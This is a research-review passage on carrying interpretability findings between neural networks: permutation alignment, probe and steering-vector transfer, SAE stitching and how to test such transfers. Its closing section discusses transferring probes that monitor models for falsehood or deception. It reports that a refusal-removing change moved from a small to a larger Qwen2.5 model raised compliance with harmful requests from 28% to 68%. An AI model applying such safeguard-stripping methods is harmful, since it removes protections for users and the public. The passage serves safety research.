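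The phases provably determine the shape. A group of units forms a disc if each unit has the same phase for a and b, and a torus (the surface of a ring) if the two phases are independent. The disc is a flattened version of the torus. Networks that receive a and b as separate vectors form the torus. Neither case produces the Clock's circle at this stage.

This is good evidence that Zhong and colleagues overstated the difference in the first hidden layer. The differences in the table above remain, since they concern how the whole network behaves. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. At that level the two networks are the same, but predicting which sums will fail after part of a network is damaged still requires knowing which version of the algorithm it runs.

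### Would aligned networks have a loss barrier?

Networks that use different frequencies would be a useful test of what loss barriers measure. No published measurement of the barrier between such networks after permutation alignment has been found so far.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. They trained pairs of two-layer transformers on modular addition with p = 97 and searched for a low-loss path between them, moving one part of the network at a time. In ten repetitions, loss along the path stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. But the path was not straight, and the method did not reorder any units. Like Lubana and colleagues' curved path, it could join networks that work differently, so it is weak evidence that the two networks share any frequencies.

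A low barrier is possible without shared frequencies. Suppose two networks with one hidden layer and no biases each have half their units unused, with weights of zero. A permutation can then pair every active unit of one network with an unused unit of the other. Averaging halves both the incoming and outgoing weights of each active unit, so the averaged network's scores are a quarter of the sum of the original scores. The correct answer still has the highest score, as it does in the very wide networks that Ito and colleagues connected without a permutation.

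If nearly all the units are active, as in Chughtai and colleagues' network with 128 units, the permutation has to blend units with different frequencies, which might well create a barrier. A barrier would make the pair another counterexample to Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, because both networks depend on a and b in the same way. An experiment could settle this by recording each network's frequencies and comparing barriers between pairs with the same frequencies and pairs with different ones.

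### Do circuits recur in language models?

There is much less evidence about recurring whole circuits in language models than about recurring single units. Chughtai and colleagues suggested looking at *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Such a head could recur in another network even if its internal axes and position among the other heads differed.

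The number-judging circuit in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* is consistent only within the Qwen family, which is compatible with weak universality among those models. But models in one family tend to share design choices and training data, so the agreement may not extend to models trained in other ways.

Circuits can also recur across tasks within one model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The mechanism works in base 10, even for months, weekdays and hours, instead of using a separate circle of the right size for each. So a small network trained only to add months might be a poor guide to how a language model does it. The finding concerns a single model, so testing whether the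 mechanism is universal would require repeating the analysis on other model families and on several seeds of the same model.

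## Can interpretability findings be carried from one network to another?

Researchers who have worked out what parts of one network do would like to reuse those findings on another. How closely the two networks must correspond depends on the kind of finding.

A label such as "this unit fires on JavaScript" can be transferred only if the new network has a matching unit, and most units don't have one. Two other common tools work on whole layers. A *probe* is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that detects a concept, such as whether a statement is true. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a layer's activations to push the network toward a concept. Either can involve many units, so a linear map between the two networks' layers may be enough to transfer it.

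A circuit description carries over to another network only if both networks share the mechanism at the level of detail described. For example, "the network adds numbers on circles" can be true of two networks that use different frequencies, but a list of which units handle which frequency is true of only one of them.

### Probes and steering vectors transfer differently

Suppose a layer of network A holds the features (x1, x2), and a layer of network B holds (x1, x1 + x2). To raise x1 by 1 in A, we add (1, 0). To do the same in B, we add (1, 1), because both of its units contain x1. But a probe for x1 has the weights (1, 0) in both networks, because B's first unit alone gives x1.

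Confusing the probe's direction with the steering vector causes errors. If we steer B along the probe's direction by adding (1, 0), x1 rises by 1, but x2 falls by 1 because the second unit, which holds x1 + x2, stays the same. If we use the steering vector (1, 1) as a probe in B, it measures 2·x1 + x2 instead of x1.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a separate rule for each. Let M_AB be a linear map from A's activations to B's, and M_BA a map in the other direction. A steering vector δ is a change in A's activations, so it becomes M_AB·δ. A probe w computes w·h_A from A's activations h_A. Since h_A is approximately M_BA·h_B, leaving out constants, the same score in B is

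w·(M_BA·h_B) = (M_BAᵀ·w)·h_B,

and the transferred probe is M_BAᵀ·w. If the two layers differ only by a rotation, both rules give the same result.

### One permutation can align many related networks

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* shows that a single permutation can align many related pairs of networks. Transferring unit labels would therefore be faster than if every pair needed its own permutation. The researchers trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and aligned them at the end of training. When they applied that permutation to earlier checkpoints of the two networks, the barrier in classification error was between 3 and 8 percentage points throughout training. Without alignment, the barrier between the trained networks was about 70 points.

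The permutation also worked for networks that were not used to find it. The researchers made copies of each network partway through training. Copies made after about the fifth pass through the data stayed connected to one another, and the original permutation aligned one network's copies with the other's.

The permutation found for the full networks even aligned pruned versions of them. The pruning method repeatedly removes the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, resets the others to earlier values and retrains, which produces a *mask* that records the weights to keep. Weight matching applied directly to the pruned networks did worse, so it missed a better permutation.

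The researchers then reordered the units to match the two networks, applied one network's pruning mask to the other, and retrained the second network. It reached its full accuracy with masks from up to 12 rounds of pruning. Each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so 12 rounds leave about 7%. Without the reordering, the masks failed at every level of pruning. Removing the second network's own smallest weights all at once failed at a lower level of pruning than the reordered masks did.

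This is good evidence that useful connections lie in corresponding places in the two networks. It is weaker evidence that labels would transfer, because the second network was retrained after pruning, which could have adapted its units to the mask.

Labels should also go directly from one network to the other. When the researchers aligned two networks to a third instead of to each other, the barrier between the two was much higher, although it shrank as the networks got wider. Passing labels along a chain of networks would probably add errors at each step.

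### Moving fine-tuning to a new release

Developers often release a new version of a pretrained network with the same design but different training data. Users who fine-tuned the old version then have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tried to use permutation to transfer the fine-tuning to the new version.

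If fine-tuning changes the old network's weights from θ_A to θ_A + τ, the difference τ is called a *task vector*. The researchers align the two pretrained networks, apply the resulting permutation π to the task vector, and add it to the new release:

θ_B + α·π(τ),

where α sets the strength of the update. The method, TransFusion, first pairs whole attention heads and then reorders the units within each pair. Reordering the units of all heads together could scatter one head's units over several heads, and the network would no longer compute the same function. To compare heads before it knows the order of their units, TransFusion uses the singular values of their weights, which don't depend on that order.

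The researchers tested this on two CLIP image models pretrained on different datasets. The table gives the new release's accuracy and the change in percentage points after they added the old task vector.

| Task | New release | No reordering | *Git Re-Basin* matching | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.02% | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| Textures | 47.50% | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |
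| Traffic signs | 43.42% | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| House numbers | 45.97% | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |

TransFusion improved results on four text tasks by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Reordering matters, since the unordered task vector hurt performance on all four image tasks. But the gains are small. The old network reached well over 95% on satellite images after fine-tuning, so TransFusion closed at most 11% of the gap to that score.

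Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, had much more success by moving the effect of fine-tuning on the activations instead of the weight changes. Their method, Ariadne, also works between networks of different sizes. It pairs blocks of layers at similar relative depths and finds the rotation Q that best maps the source's activations to the target's before fine-tuning. The change it wants in the target is

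D = (S_tuned − S_base)·Q,

where S_base and S_tuned are the source's activations before and after fine-tuning. It then calculates the change to the target's weights that comes closest to producing D.

Ariadne transferred fine-tuning from a smaller CLIP model to a larger one, raising the larger model's average accuracy on eight tasks from 73.9% to 84.5%. The better of two methods that transfer weight changes reached 77.1%, and the fine-tuned smaller model scored 93.2%. Replacing the rotation Q with a random map removed almost all of the gain, so the correspondence between the two networks' activations is essential. An unconstrained linear map did slightly worse than Q.

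These results suggest that separately pretrained networks correspond better in their activations than in their individual weights. However, all the models in the Ariadne experiments come from two families, and the gains varied widely by task. Between two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, an instruction-following score rose from 25.4% to 43.5%, but mathematics scores rose by only about one point.

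### Linear maps between language models of one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained linear maps (with an added constant) to reproduce a larger model's activations from those of a smaller model in the same family, and vice versa. A penalty pushed the two maps to undo each other.

To move a sparse autoencoder to the larger model, they map the larger model's activations down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are linear, they can be folded into the SAE's own weights. If P_down and P_up are the two maps' matrices, the new encoder and decoder weights, written for activations in rows, are

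W_enc′ = P_down·W_enc and W_dec′ = W_dec·P_up.

An SAE transferred from a smaller model to a larger one performs worse than an SAE trained on the larger model. In the transfer from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that a transferred SAE can describe only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, so an SAE from Pythia-70M can cover at most 512 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. But a transferred SAE is a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia models, starting from one took 30% to 50% less computation to reach high-quality reconstruction than training from scratch.

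Probes transferred better. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to the mapped activations of Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

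The researchers also divided the SAE latents of GPT-2 into structural ones, which still fire when a sentence keeps its grammar but changes its subject, and semantic ones, which don't. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. If so, studying a smaller model can't produce findings about the features that only the larger model has.

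Transferring a feature doesn't transfer its whole circuit. For example, one latent in the small GPT-2 reduces the activity of a particular attention head. Chen and colleagues found that the transferred latent has the same effect on a head in the medium GPT-2, but it also activates another head there, so a description of its circuit based only on the small model would be incomplete.

### Models from different families

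Sadeghi and Becker tested transfer between three larger models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the concepts they wanted to transfer. They then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment between every pair of models.

The probes were scored by how often they gave a random example with the concept a higher score than one without it, where chance is 50%. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance. The transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about the two concepts less well than the neutral texts.

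Even within one model, a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at changing the model's behaviour. The best probe for truthfulness changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the standard steering vector, which is the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Successfully transferring a probe to another network therefore shows that the network represents the concept in a linearly readable form, but not that the probe's direction controls the network's behaviour.

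### How to test a transfer

A sound test first requires excluding the concept from the data used to fit the map. If that data includes labelled examples of the concept, the map may have learned the concept from them, and success would be weak evidence about the source network. Using new inputs isn't enough if they contain the same concepts.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, set a good example for the rest of the test. They assign each word a vector in a model's hidden layer, pointing in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fit one rotation between two models' vectors on 6,000 words and test it on 300 other words that share no stem with the first 6,000.

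In a causal test, the researchers add a rotated vector to the target model's activations and measure how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words change. Pushing a model toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Across 56 comparisons between language models of different families, the changes caused by the rotated vectors and those caused by the target's own vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers. The correlation was 0.85 with the best linear map and about zero with a rotation fitted to shuffled word pairs.

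Each comparison rules out a different explanation.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A random vector with equal side effects | Whether any push would have worked |
| A map fitted on shuffled pairs | Whether the match between the networks matters |
| A randomly rotated version of the target layer | Whether a unit label depends on the original units |
| The target's own probe or vector | How much the transfer loses |

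Steering with random vectors can change a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models toward answering "I don't know" on questions where they had been wrong and inconsistent. This raised the share of such answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random vectors. They set the strengths so that both kinds of vector changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally, because otherwise a vector could look better by disrupting the model more.

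The last comparison in the table, with the target network's own vectors, can make an impressive transfer result look modest. Murphy and Brostow moved word vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never seen text. The vectors raised the target class's score by 3.1 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.06 for shuffled pairs. But the classifiers' own vectors raised it by 13.5, so the transferred vectors achieved only 23% of that effect. About two thirds of the 3.1 increase was shared by closely related classes, so much of what transferred was the general kind of object rather than the specific class.

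To test a unit label carried over from another network, researchers would use it to predict when the matched unit fires on new inputs, then disable the unit and check whether the output changes as the label implies. To test a circuit, they would need to intervene on each of its parts in this way.

### Training networks so that features land on the same units

Developers could avoid much of this work if successive networks put the same features in the same units. One option is to copy a network's early blocks into the next network and freeze them, which Brown and colleagues found made the two networks' later units match better. Labels within the copied blocks stay valid because the units and their inputs are the same. Labels in later layers would still need testing, and training can't improve the frozen blocks.

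A second option is to make the units different from the start, in the same way for every run. Bürgin and colleagues analyse layers whose weights are

F + D ⊙ W,

where W holds the trainable weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and F and D contain numbers that never change. F adds a fixed amount to each weight, and D can scale a trainable weight or switch it off.

Suppose F gives unit 1 the fixed weights (5, 0) and unit 2 the fixed weights (0, 5), and D leaves all trainable weights as they are. The layer needs one unit with total weights (6, 0) and another with (0, 6). If unit 1 has the total weights (6, 0), the trainable weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their squares add up to 2. If unit 2 has them instead, the trainable weights are (−5, 6) and (6, −5), and their squares add up to 122. Weight decay should therefore favour the first arrangement in every run.

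Making the units formally different isn't always enough. If D switches off one pixel for a unit but a neighbouring pixel always has the same value, the unit can use the neighbour instead. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different weights switched off in different units and F set to zero. The barrier between separate runs was large until they reordered the units.

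How the data spreads information over the inputs can affect whether such a layer fixes the order of its units. In one experiment, researchers copied each of two independent values to between one and ten inputs. With F again set to zero, separate runs connected without reordering when there were few copies, but a high barrier separated them when there were many, because each unit could get the same information from several inputs.

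Fixed weights can also fail when the data varies in only a few directions. Two units may have very different fixed weights that produce nearly the same response to every real input. For randomly chosen fixed weights, Bürgin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the smallest difference between any two units, as it appears on the data. It grows in proportion to

√k · m^(−2/k),

where m is the number of units and k the number of directions in which the data varies. For 64 units, this is about 0.02 when k is 2 and 4.4 when k is 32. In networks with 64 units and fixed weights, averaging two runs without reordering cost 46.4 percentage points of accuracy when k was 2, but only 6.1 points when k was 32.

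Large fixed weights make the order of the units more stable, but they limit what training can change. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the trainable part is small enough, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one with random features and can't approximate some functions well. The units would then recur partly because the designers had chosen their responses in advance. The researchers suggest that stable units could make unit-level interpretability more reliable, but they did not test whether labels transfer.

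### Safety checks on a retrained successor

Suppose developers have a probe that detects when a model's answer is false and want to use it on a successor. If they fine-tuned the successor from the old model, the two probably have much the same unit order and axes, so the old probe is worth trying unchanged. If they pretrained it from new random weights, they need a map between the two models. None of these studies tests a safety check on a successor of this kind. The closest evidence comes from Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes and from the transfer of fine-tuning to a new release of CLIP.

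Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of a probe's advantage over chance, but a safety check usually has to work with few false alarms, and they can lose more of their performance there. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the distance between the average scores of the two classes, relative to their spread, and the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of it. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, and the target's own probe ranks a random pair correctly 97% of the time. If each probe's threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless cases, the target's own probe catches about 63% of the harmful ones, while the transferred probe would catch between 28% and 41%.

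The old threshold may also produce a different false-alarm rate in the successor, so developers would have to set it again on the successor's activations. If they have enough labelled examples, they can train a new probe instead. Transfer is more useful when labels are scarce, or when the finding took a lot of work, as with a large set of interpreted SAE latents.

Old labels can also be wrong for the new model. A true statement is true whichever model reads it, but models differ in which answers they know. Sadeghi and Becker found only moderate agreement among three models on which questions they could not answer. Labels for deception or for awareness of being tested would probably have the same problem, because they describe what a particular model is doing. The new model may also have dangerous features that the old one lacked, and a map from the old model gives developers no labels for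 those.

Transfer can weaken safeguards as well as extend them. Rinaldi and colleagues took a change that removes refusals in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and used Ariadne to transfer it to one with 1.5 billion. The larger model then complied with 68% of harmful requests, up from 28%, and its score on a general ability test fell by less than three points. This requires the larger model's weights, but not a fine-tuned copy of it. Developers who release a family of open-weight models should therefore expect that an attack on the smallest may partly work on the others.

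Developers can use a transferred check to decide where to look in the successor. Before relying on it, they need to measure its missed cases and false alarms on the successor's behaviour. If they plan to use it to change that behaviour, they also need to test the intervention on the successor.
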